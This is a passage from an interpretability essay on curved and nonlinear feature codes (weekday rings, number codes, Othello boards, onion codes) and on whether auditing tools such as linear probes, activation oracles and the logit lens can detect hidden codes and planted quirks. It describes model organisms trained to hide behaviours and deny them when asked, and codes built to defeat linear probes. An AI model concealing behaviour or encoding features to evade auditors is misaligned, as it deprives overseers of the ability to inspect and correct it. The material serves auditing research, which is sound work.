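The arcs might instead represent uncertainty between two days. Gupta and colleagues tested this with sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", varying how strongly they favoured each day. As the sentence became more balanced, the activation stayed at the angle of one of the two days and moved towards the centre rather than around the ring. The average radius was 21% to 27% smaller at an even split. Once the sentence favoured the other day, most activations were at that day's angle. For neighbouring days, the two groups of activations were too close to separate cleanly.

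Storing uncertainty as distance from the centre looks rather like a radius code, and ordinary training produced it. But the experiment measured only the weekday plane, so a linear copy of the uncertainty may exist in other dimensions, as the intensity axis does for the cones in GPT-2. Nobody has tested whether the model uses the radius.

For natural text, Gupta and colleagues collected 49,678 web page excerpts, each ending in a weekday. The raw activations were widely scattered. To find out why, they replaced the last word of each excerpt with each of the other six days and subtracted the average activation of the seven versions. The scatter within each day fell from 0.65 to 0.23 of the ring's radius, leaving seven distinct clusters with mostly empty arcs between them. The preceding text had mainly shifted all seven points together, as we would expect if the model represents the context and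 the day as vectors and adds them.

#### Sensitivity to small changes

Earlier work had found that models respond weakly to small changes around naturally occurring activations, and more strongly elsewhere. Gupta and colleagues made small changes to the weekday token in layer 2 and measured the effect at the end of the sentence, about seven-eighths of the way through the network. Sensitivity had seven minima, one at each day, which extended inwards and outwards from the ring like spokes. The table shows how many times more sensitive each model was between the days than at the days themselves.

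| Direction of the change | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| Random, outside the weekday subspace | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| All directions combined | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

This also explains the smooth steering that Wurgaft and colleagues observed. They changed activations in layer 28, where few layers remain before the output, so a smooth change in the activation produces a smooth change in the answer. When Gupta and colleagues changed layer 2 on the same kind of prompt, the answer moved in steps, hardly changing near each day and changing rapidly in between.

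I think the sensitivity results are weaker evidence for seven separate states than the tests of clock time and natural text are. With all directions combined, Llama is only 12% more sensitive between the days, and GPT-2 XL shows almost no pattern except along the ring. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that low sensitivity may not reliably identify natural activations.

#### What remains of the original finding

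The days are still in calendar order around a circle, and the plane still encodes the day that the model uses. The case for treating the weekday feature as multidimensional also depends little on whether the ring is continuous. At the tolerance that Engels and colleagues illustrate, a uniform ring has a mixture index of about 22%. Seven exact points have an index of 29%, because a line can pass through two of them but no narrow band contains three.

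However, the seven clusters could also be described more simply as seven one-dimensional features, one per day, whose directions the model packs into a plane. The toy network of Elhage and colleagues packed five features into two dimensions in a similar way. This description does not explain why the days are in calendar order.

### Why the calendar forms a circle

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) attributes the order to how often words occur near each other. The researchers derived their theory for word embedding models such as word2vec, which give each word one fixed vector and learn only from pairs of words that occur together.

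For each pair of words, we can divide how often they occur together by how often they would by chance. The logarithm of this ratio is roughly the pair's association score. Training makes the inner product of two word vectors approximate their score. If the vectors have too few dimensions to fit every score, training keeps the patterns that account for most of the scores, which are the eigenvectors of the score table with the largest eigenvalues.

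In real text, the association between two months depends mostly on how far apart they are in the year. January and March are about as strongly associated as June and August. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry. It makes each row in the table of associations the row above it shifted by one place, and the eigenvectors of such a table are always sine and cosine waves.

Take four seasons and suppose, with made-up numbers, that each has a score of 3 with itself, 1 with its neighbours and 0 with the opposite season. One pattern is 1 for spring, 0 for summer, −1 for autumn and 0 for winter. Multiplying the table by it gives (3, 0, −3, 0), the same pattern three times as large, so its eigenvalue is 3. The same pattern shifted by one season also has an eigenvalue of 3. A pattern that alternates between 1 and −1 has an eigenvalue of 1. The remaining pattern is constant and drops out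 when we subtract the average vector. Scaling each pattern by the square root of its eigenvalue gives the coordinates:

| Season | First wave | Shifted wave | Alternating pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 1.22 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Summer | 0 | 1.22 | −0.5 |
| Autumn | −1.22 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Winter | 0 | −1.22 | −0.5 |

The first two columns put the seasons in order around a circle, and the third adds a smaller ripple out of the plane. Months have more ripples, which get smaller as their frequency increases. Karkada and colleagues can predict the size of each ripple if association falls off exponentially with distance. By the same reasoning, they predict an open, rippled curve for sequences that don't wrap around, such as historical years.

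The predictions closely matched word embeddings trained on Wikipedia, and also matched text embedding models and large language models. Karkada and colleagues then deleted the associations between months from the Wikipedia table, and the months still formed a circle in the right order. Other words carry the same information, because "ski" occurs more with December and "beach" more with August. Adding a handful of strongly seasonal words to the months recovered the order, but adding number words didn't.

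This is strong evidence for word embeddings. For large language models, the evidence is only that the shapes match, since nobody retrained one on altered statistics. Language models can also use context, which the theory ignores. For example, "May" is ambiguous on its own, and the representations of the months become more circular in later layers if the prompt makes clear that "May" is a month.

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) gives a related reason to prefer calendar order. If features are correlated, a network can arrange them so that their interference reinforces the signal and does not have to be suppressed. Weight decay favours this arrangement because suppressing interference with a ReLU requires a direction of about unit length for every feature, so the total size of the weights grows with the number of features.

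Neither explanation requires the model to represent anything between one month and the next. The theory by Karkada and colleagues predicts the positions of the words, and the curve through them is only a convenient description. The theory is therefore compatible with a model that has seven separate weekday states.

### Curved codes for numbers

Numbers have both periodic and logarithmic structure. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied the vectors that models assign to the numbers from 0 to 999. In every system they examined, these vectors varied with periods of 2, 5 and 10. Even the raw frequencies of numbers in text had the same periods.

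But the periodic signal didn't guarantee that a linear probe could read a number's last digit. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, probes scored 85 for a transformer and 78 for a newer recurrent network, but about 0 for an LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, trained on the same data. The LSTM's period-10 signal was stronger than the transformer's, but much larger differences between numbers with the same last digit obscured it.

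Ordinary training on text left a linear probe for a number's last digit at chance on the LSTM. This may be because the LSTM's vectors do not represent the last digit as a feature. The digit could be looked up from any vector that identifies the number, but nothing suggests that the LSTM does this. Adding residual connections, which carry a layer's input past it to the next layer, made the digit linearly readable. When every number in a transformer's training text was replaced with a random one of the same overall frequency, the periodic signal survived but the probe fell to chance.

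Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, found that the distance between two numbers' activations depends more on their ratio than on their difference. The activations for 10 and 20 are about as far apart as those for 100 and 200. This held in all the middle-to-late layers he tested in Llama and Mistral, and an additional test on Qwen gave a consistent result.

His causal test mostly failed where this structure was strongest. In layer 23 of Llama, moving the activation along the direction for magnitude changed the probability of the model's answer to a comparison by 0.001 on average, hardly more than moving it in a random direction did. In layer 5, where the structure was weaker, the change was 0.028, about four times the effect of a random direction. Both effects are small, and a straight-line intervention might miss a mechanism that uses a curve, but the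 results are not evidence that the later layers use the logarithmic geometry. The periodic features that Feucht and colleagues found did change the model's answers, but only when they amplified the features to ten times their normal strength.

### Curved features and linear probes

Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* calls the evidence for curved geometry in networks "abundant and undeniable". Goodfire, an interpretability company that employs several of the researchers behind the steering and arithmetic studies, argues that tools should take this geometry into account. The results of Wurgaft and colleagues support this argument for steering.

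The circular arrangement is not an obstacle to reading the day from an activation. The probe that Engels and colleagues used to locate the circle is itself linear, with one weighted sum for each coordinate of the plane. Choosing the nearest of the seven average activations is also linear, because the squared distances from an activation *x* to any two averages both contain |*x*|², which cancels in the comparison and leaves a weighted sum. Gupta and colleagues decoded the day from a fitted weekday subspace with near-perfect accuracy on new text, although this is an easy test at the weekday token itself, where the word names the day.

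The ripples let linear probes separate groups that they couldn't separate in the plane of the circle. In that plane, spring and autumn lie at opposite corners of a square, with summer and winter at the other two. This is the XOR arrangement, so no line separates one pair from the other, but the third column of the table separates them exactly. Similarly, the seven weekday averages that Gupta and colleagues computed span six dimensions, so a weighted sum and a threshold can divide them into any two groups. A probe on the full activation can therefore separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other days, provided that noise doesn't swamp the smaller dimensions.

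The ripples also help a probe read position in the cycle as a single number. For many evenly spaced points, the best weighted sum of the plain circle's two coordinates explains 6/π² ≈ 61% of the variance in position. Adding the next four pairs of waves raises this to 89%. Karkada and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain why linear probes can recover historical years from curved representations. The logarithmic scale is even easier to read because the logarithm always increases with the number, so a threshold on one is equivalent to a threshold on the other. Cacioli suggests that this smooth compression is why linear probes for numbers work.

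The circles are therefore evidence against the claim that every feature has a single direction, but only weak evidence that ordinary training hides features from linear probes the way the BlueDot model hides country. Unlike that planted code, the weekday circle gives each class a different average activation. The statistics of language that produce the circle also produce the extra dimensions that make it easier to read.

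## Whether current methods would notice a natural nonlinear code

Linear probes can read the circles in language models, so the onion code remains the clearest case of ordinary training producing a code that linear probes can't read. Such codes may be rare, or current methods may seldom detect them. Engels and colleagues found the circles with sparse autoencoders, which learn directions, so it isn't surprising that directions can describe them. Csordás and colleagues turned to the onion hypothesis only after two linear hypotheses had failed. They also knew exactly what the network had to remember, which someone auditing a language model rarely does.

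A search for nonlinear codes can also produce false positives, because a flexible enough probe can compute a feature that the network never computed. More flexible methods produce more of these false positives, although they also miss fewer real codes.

### Features that take up little variance

A researcher who has no labels for a feature has to look for it with methods such as principal component analysis and sparse autoencoders, which favour whatever accounts for most of the variation in the activations. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Representation biases* that this variation is a poor guide to what a network computes.

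Their main example comes from an experiment in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, in which Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained a four-layer network to output two yes/no features from lists of 32 binary inputs. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The remaining 27 inputs were noise. The network learned to output both features perfectly on new lists.

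They then predicted the activation of every unit in the last hidden layer from one feature at a time. The easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one only about 5%. For a feature that is on half the time, this share is proportional to the squared distance between the average activations with the feature on and with it off, so the averages were at least three times as far apart for the easy feature as for the hard one. In a plot of the first two principal components, the activations form two clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, and the hard feature has no visible effect.

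The easy feature explains more of the variance than the hard one partly because the network learns it first. Training the network on the hard feature before the easy one narrowed this gap. The other reason is that a network can compute a hard feature in several ways. For example, the XOR of two inputs is "at least one but not both", and it is also "the first without the second, or the second without the first". The hidden units that compute XOR in these two ways carry different information, so the variance spreads over more dimensions. The gap disappeared when Lampinen and colleagues trained the hard feature first and also counted the variance explained by all 16 patterns of its four inputs.

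The preference for easy features has exceptions. In one image task, a ResNet network represented shape more strongly than colour, although it learned colour faster. Some optimisers produced a slight preference for the hard feature when combined with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training.

The experiment is only indirect evidence about nonlinear codes. The hard feature is a nonlinear function of the *input*, but the output layer reads both features from the last hidden layer by a weighted sum, so a linear probe trained with the right labels could read both too. The main risk is that searches without labels would miss a faint feature, and this risk is greater if the code is also nonlinear. In the toy onion code with scales 1 and 0.1, the second token accounts for only about 1% of the variance, so an autoencoder that ignored it would lose very little reconstruction accuracy.

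Lampinen and colleagues warn of a "streetlight effect", in which a field studies the features that are easiest to detect. Causal interventions don't remove this problem, because researchers usually intervene on features they have already found. A strong change to one feature can also mask another's contribution, so an explanation that seems complete may cover only one of several mechanisms.

Lampinen and colleagues discuss homomorphic encryption as an extreme case. These cryptographic schemes let a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The calculation works even though the intermediate values have no readable format, so a system can compute with features that no ordinary probe would find. But such schemes are too slow for many practical uses, and Lampinen and colleagues suggest that similar constraints may push trained networks towards simpler formats.

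### Linear probes that read directions the model ignores

Researchers can also stop searching too early when a linear probe scores well. Emneby, Yocum and Allen found in *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) that linear probes can decode a quantity very accurately along directions that barely affect the model's output.

They compared ordinary least squares, which chooses the weights that minimise the squared error, with ridge regression, which adds a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared weights. If we describe the activations by their principal components, the probe's weight on each component is

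*w* = covariance with the target / (variance of the component + λ/*n*),

where *n* is the number of examples and λ = 0 for ordinary least squares.

Suppose the target has a variance of 1 and there are 8,000 examples. A component that the model uses has a variance of 4 and a covariance of 1 with the target, so its weight without a penalty is 1/4 = 0.25. An irrelevant component has a variance of 0.0001. Its covariance with the target will typically be about 0.0001 by chance, which gives it a weight of 1, four times that of the useful component. A penalty with λ/*n* = 1 reduces the useful component's weight only to 0.2, but reduces the irrelevant one's to about 0.0001.

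Emneby and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B with 8,000 prompts about people born between 1900 and 1999. They trained probes to predict birth year from the activation at the end of each name. To test a probe's direction, they replaced one person's component along that direction with another person's, then checked whether the model predicted the second person's birth decade. They also trained a direction to do well on this intervention, regardless of how well it decoded birth year.

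| Direction | Decoding error | Intervention error | Angle to the intervention-trained direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | 0.07 | 13.7 | 85° |
| Ridge regression | 0.25 | 7.1 | 26° |
| Trained on interventions | 0.69 | 6.4 | 0° |

Leaving the activation alone gives an intervention error of 13.7, so the ordinary probe's direction was useless for changing the answer, even though the probe decoded birth year best on the data used to fit it. For ridge regression, Emneby and colleagues chose the penalty that gave the lowest intervention error. The ridge probe was still trained only to decode, so its closeness to the intervention-trained direction is informative.

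Testing on new data revealed the problem in Llama, where the ordinary probe's error rose from 0.05 to 0.38 while the ridge probe's barely changed. It did not reveal the problem in a small transformer trained on sequences from a process with three hidden states. The ordinary probe's error on held-out data was about a tenth of the ridge probe's in that model, yet steering along the ordinary probe's directions had almost no effect.

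A model could therefore use a nonlinear code for a quantity while a linear probe reads that quantity from faint traces the model doesn't use. A researcher would then conclude that the feature is linear and stop looking. Emneby and colleagues didn't find such a case, since ridge regression found linear directions that influence the output in both models. They tested only one language model, and their theory covers continuous quantities, while most probes are for categories.

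### Flexible maps that do the computation themselves

Researchers can make the opposite mistake even when they use a causal intervention. Suppose a layer stores two features, *a* and *b*, each +1 or −1, along perpendicular directions, and later layers multiply them. A researcher suspects that this layer has already computed the product and looks for it with an invertible map that turns (*a*, *b*) into (*ab*, *b*).

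In one example, the base input is (1, 1) and the other input is (1, −1), whose product is −1. The base is also (1, 1) in the new coordinates, and replacing its first coordinate with −1 gives (−1, 1). The inverse map turns this into *a* = −1 and *b* = 1. The later layers multiply the two and output −1, as the researcher's hypothesis predicts. The hypothesis passes this test for every pair of inputs, although the layer hasn't computed the product. If the map may only rotate the two coordinates, no angle works for every pair.

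Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved a far more general version in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. They studied causal abstraction, a framework in which a network implements an algorithm if interventions on the network have the same effects as matching interventions on the algorithm's variables. Researchers match the network to the algorithm with an *alignment map*, an invertible function that turns a layer's activation into new coordinates and assigns some of them to the algorithm's variables. Most published work uses a rotation or another linear map, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be linear.

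Their theorem has five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Every layer gives different inputs different activations, so no layer loses information about the input.
- In every layer, each possible output has some activation that produces it.
- The algorithm's steps fit into the network's layers in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task correctly on every input.

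Under these conditions, any algorithm that solves the same task has an alignment map under which every interchange intervention gives the predicted result. Because each activation identifies its input, the map can in effect look up the input, run the algorithm on it and write the variable's value into one coordinate. The spare coordinates keep the remaining information. After an intervention, the inverse map can return an activation that produces the output the algorithm requires.

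The theorem guarantees only that such a map exists. Sutter and colleagues describe it as a form of extreme overfitting, since the map may need perfect knowledge of the network. They therefore tested whether gradient descent can learn these maps from data.

In one set of experiments, Sutter and colleagues used indirect object identification, the INTERPBENCH task in which a model names the person who receives something. The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named. They looked for this variable in Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, using a small invertible neural network as the alignment map.

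In models with random weights, the interventions worked 100% of the time at every size. The map also aligned the algorithm, though less accurately, with fully trained versions of the two smallest models, which can't do the task. This goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. A successful intervention with a map this flexible is therefore not evidence that the network represents the variable.

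In the largest model, the eight-layer nonlinear map was almost perfect throughout training, even before the model began to learn the task around step 3,000. The linear map came close to perfect only in the fully trained model, and its accuracy followed a similar trend to the model's. Sutter and colleagues write that this might lead one to favour the linear representation hypothesis, but that they can't justify the intuition formally. The linear map sometimes scored higher than the model, so it may have learned part of the task too.

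Sutter and colleagues' main experiments, on a simpler task, show that flexible maps can also obscure *where* a network computes something. They trained a small network to take two pairs of vectors and decide whether the vectors match in both pairs or in neither. With linear maps, the variables for whether each pair matched were much harder to manipulate in the third layer than in the first. With nonlinear maps, the interventions worked almost perfectly in every layer.

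These maps have practical limits. One proposed algorithm for the equality task carried the first vector forward, and interventions based on it stayed at about 50% accuracy with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their nonlinear map. A more useful result for an auditor is that the nonlinear map for the language task worked on new sentences only when the names in them had also appeared in its training sentences.

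Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who allow only linear maps are assuming in advance how networks store information, but if they allow any map, success becomes almost meaningless. There is no agreed way to choose a level of flexibility in between.

### How the Othello board became linear

In the Othello experiments, researchers reported a nonlinear code that later turned out to have a simpler linear description. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) described an eight-layer transformer that learned to predict legal Othello moves. The model received only lists of moves, yet probes could recover the positions of the discs. Nonlinear probes did this much better than linear ones, which suggested that the model stored the board nonlinearly.

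In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) used probes that classified each square as "mine", "yours" or empty, where "mine" means the colour of the player whose turn it is. Earlier probes had classified each square as black, white or empty. The table gives accuracy at three of the eight points they probed in the model.

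| Probe | First | Fifth | Eighth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, black/white/empty | 62.2% | 75.0% | 74.4% |
| Nonlinear, black/white/empty | 63.4% | 97.5% | 98.3% |
| Linear, mine/yours/empty | 90.9% | 99.0% | 99.5% |

On average over a full game, about 34 of the 64 squares hold a disc, so a probe that identified every empty square and assigned disc colours at random would score about 73%. The linear probe for colour scored 75%, which suggests it was probably identifying the empty squares and doing little better than chance on the discs.

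To see why the new labels help, let *m* be +1 for a disc that belongs to the player about to move and −1 for one that belongs to the opponent. Let *t* be +1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. Black discs are then the ones for which *m* and *t* have the same sign. If the model stores *m* and *t* along separate directions, its activations for a given square form the four corners of a square in the plane:

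| Player to move | Disc | Position (*m*, *t*) |
|---|---|---|
| Black | black | (1, 1) |
| Black | white | (−1, 1) |
| White | black | (−1, −1) |
| White | white | (1, −1) |

Black discs occupy two opposite corners and white discs occupy the other two, so no line separates the colours. This is an XOR code for colour. But a vertical line through the centre perfectly separates "mine" from "yours". Both sets of labels apply to the same activations but group the four points differently.

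Every XOR code can be relabelled this way. A network that stores *a* as (*ab*, *b*) also stores the product *ab* along the first axis, where a linear probe can read it. In the BlueDot puzzle, a linear probe could separate texts that mention exactly one of food and a country from texts that mention both or neither. If any relabelling were accepted, no XOR code would count as nonlinear. Each coordinate of an activation is a linear feature under *some* description of the text, however strange, so the new label needs evidence from outside the probe.

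An Othello model has plenty of reason to distinguish the current player's discs from the opponent's. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out that the rules for a legal move depend only on this distinction. Nanda and colleagues also found attention heads that attended only to the current player's earlier moves, or only to the opponent's. The puzzle is different because its model must output whether a text mentions a country, regardless of whether the text also mentions food.

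The interventions were less decisive. Nanda and colleagues added a vector to the activations to switch a disc from "yours" to "mine", then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The average number of errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10. The earlier method, which edited the activations using a nonlinear probe for colour, did almost as well, with 0.12 errors. A nonlinear description can therefore pass a causal test even when a simple linear one explains the same behaviour.

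Yuan and Søgaard (2025) later trained seven language models on Othello, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and found that they learned very similar features of the board (*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*). This suggests that the learned board representation wasn't peculiar to one model.

Nanda and colleagues doubt that "natural" labels can be fully objective. Newton's law of gravity uses the square of the distance between two objects, so a network that computes gravitational forces might well store the squared distance along a direction. One could call this a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of its square, so it matters what later layers do with the stored value.

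### What would establish a natural nonlinear code

Researchers can also look for nonlinear features by training a map on interventions, which avoids assuming that features are directions. In *Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models*, Kim (2026) learned an invertible nonlinear map this way and used it to steer two chat models. A linear map trained with the same objective had far less effect. The nonlinear map worked best in the middle layers.

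The comparison with the linear map is some evidence for a nonlinear feature, and the differences between layers suggest that the method can't produce the effect from arbitrary activations. But Kim's main experiments don't include a network with random weights, the control that exposed the problem in Sutter and colleagues' work. Established linear methods also changed the same behaviour about as much, although they edited the activations in many more places. The result therefore doesn't establish a nonlinear feature.

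A convincing case for a natural nonlinear code would start with a probe that decodes the feature accurately on held-out data. That data should differ from the training data in ways that rule out memorisation, for instance by containing new names as well as new sentences. The same probe should also fail on an untrained copy of the network. If it succeeds there, it is probably computing the feature from other information about the input. Even a probe that passes both checks might be combining features that the network hasn't yet combined, so researchers should test for those features separately.

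Linear maps should then fail under every sensible relabelling. A relabelling is sensible if there is a reason for it besides the probe's score, such as a rule of the task or evidence that later layers respond to the relabelled feature. The linear probes should take the whole layer as input, because several BlueDot entrants created a nonlinear shape in a few dimensions while a linear copy remained in the others. Researchers should try several penalties on the weights. If a linear probe succeeds, they still need to test whether its direction affects the output, since Emneby and colleagues show that it may not.

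The last requirement is a causal test with a restricted map. Researchers should specify the form of the code before they fit it, leave only a few parameters to fit, and predict how the output will change for inputs they didn't use for fitting. The intervention should fail if they alter the proposed form or use an untrained network, and linear interventions should fail on the same task. The onion interventions meet most of these standards, with a simple formula for the scales and a control that removes their decay. A restricted map can still be wrong, but it is much less able to perform the task itself.

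The weekday ring is a practical place to apply these tests in language models. When a sentence could refer to either of two days, the activation moves towards the centre of the ring. Researchers could first check whether a linear probe on the whole activation can read the degree of uncertainty for pairs of days left out of its training data. If it can't, they could change only the activation's distance from the centre and measure whether the model divides its probability more evenly between the two days.

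## Realistic threat or artificial worst case

A planted code can resemble a natural one in its geometry, the pressure that produced it, how later layers use it, and how hard it is to detect. The table compares the codes described so far on these four points. Both planted columns describe the BlueDot puzzle's country feature, which is a radius code in its plane and looks like an XOR code along the plane's most important axis.

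| Test | Planted radius code | Planted XOR code | Natural onion code | Natural weekday circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry | Country sentences near a centre, others farther out | Direction for country reverses with food | Tokens share directions, at shrinking magnitudes | Seven clusters around a ring, in calendar order |
| Pressure | Probably a penalty on linear readability | The same | Task loss only, with few units and fed-back outputs | Task loss only, with the order coming from word statistics |
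| Use | Moving a sentence inwards or outwards flips the answer 82–99% of the time | The same edits, seen along one axis | Replacing one token works 83–87% of the time in the smallest networks | Moving the day within the plane changes the answer, but Llama does the arithmetic elsewhere |
| Difficulty | Linear probe 44.5%, nonlinear probe 97% | Linear probe 43%, or 93% after correcting for food | Linear probe 1%, small neural network 4%, step-by-step probe 97% | A linear probe reads the day |

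(The onion percentages appear to count whole sequences, so they aren't directly comparable with the percentages for a yes/no feature.)

The radius code and the onion code are the closest match in geometry because both store information in magnitudes. Even so, a tool that solves the puzzle won't necessarily find an onion code. In the two-token toy onion code, "b, c" is (0, 1, 0.1) and "c, b" is (0, 0.1, 1). These vectors have the same length, so a probe that measures distance from the origin can't tell them apart.

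A general quadratic rule, which is enough for the puzzle, also fails. The four sequences made of b and c lie on a straight line in activation space, because their last two entries add up to 1.1. Their order along the line is "b, b", "b, c", "c, b", "c, c", so the answer to "is the second token c?" goes no, yes, no, yes. A quadratic function can change sign at most twice along a line, and this one would have to change three times. In the longer toy code with nine tokens, the 512 sequences of b and c also lie on a line, and the answer for the ninth token alternates from each sequence to the next, so a polynomial would need a degree of at least 511 to give the right answers.

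Trained GRUs are less extreme than the toy, but the one-shot neural network's 4% score suggests the difficulty is real. An auditor could add quadratic probes to a linear toolkit, solve the BlueDot puzzle, and still miss an onion code. In this respect, the planted BlueDot code is easier to find than the natural onion code, so calling it a "worst case" is misleading.

The readable XOR directions that Marks observed in models cause a different problem, which *Compressed Computation* also describes. Suppose a researcher trains a probe for one of the two features using only texts in which the other is absent. In those texts the feature and the XOR always agree, so the probe may learn either. If it learns the XOR, it will give the wrong answer whenever the other feature is present. This probe would look accurate in training and mislead the auditor later, whereas the puzzle's linear probe scores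 near chance from the start, which warns the auditor.

The largest mismatch in the table is in pressure. Neither natural code needed a term in the loss that targeted its form.

### How construction affects test results

Nobody seems to have planted the same geometry by several methods and compared how well tools find it each time. The closest evidence comes from studies that plant behaviours in language models. It applies to encodings only by analogy, because the researchers chose the behaviours and let training determine how the models stored them.

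In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 model organisms from two language models with about a billion parameters each. Every organism had one of three harmless quirks: it treated eight false facts about baking cakes as true, favoured Italian food, or brought up submarines whenever a conversation turned to the military.

Six of the seven training methods start from a finished chat model and train it further. The model is trained to imitate transcripts that show the quirk, is trained on documents that convey it, or learns from pairs of responses to prefer the one with the quirk. Each of these three methods also has a version that mixes in an equal amount of unrelated data. The seventh, integrated training, repeats the preference-learning stage of the original model's development with the quirk included in the data. This is probably closer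 to how an ordinary model would pick up an unwanted habit.

A strong quirk is easier to find than a weak one, so Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the training until organisms with the same quirk showed it about equally often. On held-out prompts, nearly all had rates within six percentage points of the integrated version's. The researchers also created 96 distilled variants, in which a clean model of the other architecture learned the quirk by imitating the outputs of either an organism or a model that was simply instructed to show it.

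One of their tools was the activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions in plain English about another model's activations. They applied it to prompts unrelated to the quirk. A second language model, which hadn't been told the quirk, guessed what it was from the oracle's answers.

| How the model acquired the quirk | Correct guesses with the activation oracle |
|---|---|
| Trained directly, all methods | 41.1% |
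| Trained directly, integrated method only | 10.8% |
| Distilled from organisms, all methods | 16.3% |
| Distilled from transcript-trained organisms | 28.9% |
| Distilled from document-trained organisms | 21.7% |
| Distilled from preference-trained organisms | 5.6% |

Integrated training gave the lowest or second-lowest scores for almost every quirk and architecture, both with the oracle and with steering along the average difference between the organism's activations and the original model's. Results were less consistent with the *logit lens*, which applies a model's final readout to an earlier activation to see which words score highest. With the Italian food quirk, the integrated organism wasn't unusually hard to read using this tool.

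Other choices had less predictable effects. Mixing in unrelated data had made quirks harder to find in earlier work, but here it clearly lowered the oracle's accuracy in two of eight comparisons, raised it in two and made little difference in four. Szablewski and colleagues also retrained the cake organisms with the training data in a different order, and the scores barely changed. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the differences between methods, although the cake quirk was already hard to find, so its scores had less room to vary.

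They suggest that ordinary organisms may be easy to interpret partly because their training text is stylistically odd. A distilled model is trained only on the organism's fairly normal responses, not on that text. If they are right, interpretability tools succeeded on earlier organisms partly by detecting the training data rather than the behaviour.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) reported a similar pattern in much larger models. They gave each copy of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as excessive deference to users, and trained it not to admit to the behaviour when asked. They used two ways of instilling each behaviour and two ways of discouraging confession, which produced 56 model organisms. An AI agent then investigated each one with various tools and listed ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

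With chat access alone, the agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. Tools for inspecting the model's internals raised its success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on organisms that were trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession. The same tools made almost no difference on organisms trained on transcripts. The most successful tool, which didn't use activations, had another language model write many different openings for the organism to continue. It raised the agent's success rate to 58.0%.

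#### Matching behaviour isn't enough

In October, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, re-evaluated 19 of the organisms that Szablewski and colleagues had released and repeated the audits with the activation oracle and the logit lens. They also measured things the original study hadn't controlled for: general knowledge, the quality of ordinary conversation, and whether the organism's written reasoning and activations resembled those of the model it came from.

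Two cake organisms both expressed the quirk 71% of the time, but one answered ordinary questions normally and the other repeated itself. The logit lens found cake-related words more often in the normal one. Across the 19 organisms, success with the logit lens correlated with general knowledge (0.76), conversation quality (0.61) and natural-looking reasoning (0.58).

Szablewski and colleagues' results might suggest that a more realistic organism is harder to read. Wang and colleagues found roughly the opposite for the logit lens, if "realistic" means close to the original model. These findings can both be true because the tools respond to different things. The two comparisons also differ, since integrated training changes where the quirk's data comes from, while Wang and colleagues' correlations concern how much the training damaged the model. But some of the variation that Szablewski and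 colleagues attributed to the training method may come from damage to the models, even though their basic check for coherent text flagged only one distilled organism and no others.

The sample has only nineteen organisms and mixes three quirks with several training methods, so the correlations don't establish that damage causes the logit lens to fail. A separate test provides some evidence that it does. Wang and colleagues took 80 organisms with hidden decision rules, such as when to recommend buying a car, and retrained each rule by preference learning. The original organisms had scored only 47% as well as the base model on natural-looking reasoning, and retraining recovered much of the loss. The logit lens improved most on the organisms whose general abilities had improved most.

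They therefore recommend preference learning over imitation and advise against mixing in chat data by default. They also recommend averaging an organism's weights with the original model's, which weakens the behaviour somewhat but reduces the damage. In a new set of medical organisms with demographic biases, an auditing agent's success again correlated with these measures of quality.

#### What carries over to planted encodings

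These studies tested whether tools could identify a behaviour, not whether the models stored it linearly, so the distilled organisms aren't evidence of natural nonlinear codes. A quirk could be hard to find because it leaves a faint linear trace, because the prompts don't activate it, or because the oracle was trained on activations unlike those of the organism.

The dependence on construction probably does carry over, though. If the same quirk at the same strength can be easy or hard to detect depending on how it was trained in, the same is likely true of a radius code. There is already some sign of this in the BlueDot entries, where making a model rely on its planted shells somewhat reduced its performance on the other features, the kind of damage Wang and colleagues measured. A testbed with one geometry planted in one way therefore gives only one of a wide range of possible results. A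 more informative test would plant the geometry in several ways and report how each model performs on everything else.

### Where a hidden code could come from

A code that defeats linear probes might arise from unaided training, from a side pressure during training, or from someone inserting it deliberately. How realistic a planted code is depends on which of these it is meant to represent.

#### Unaided training

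The evidence so far mostly shows models storing features as directions, or as circles for cyclic concepts such as weekdays, when they have enough room and nothing interferes with the storage. The best planted counterparts are the separate directions of a Tracr model, which Lindner and colleagues offered only as a "minimum bar", or a ring of discrete clusters like the one Gupta and colleagues found for weekdays. The puzzle's radius code is a poor model of this situation.

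An XOR code is a better candidate, but only for the case Yang and colleagues describe, in which a ReLU network carries the code over from its inputs. A planted XOR code could represent this case if the builder put the XOR structure into the inputs and did not change the loss.

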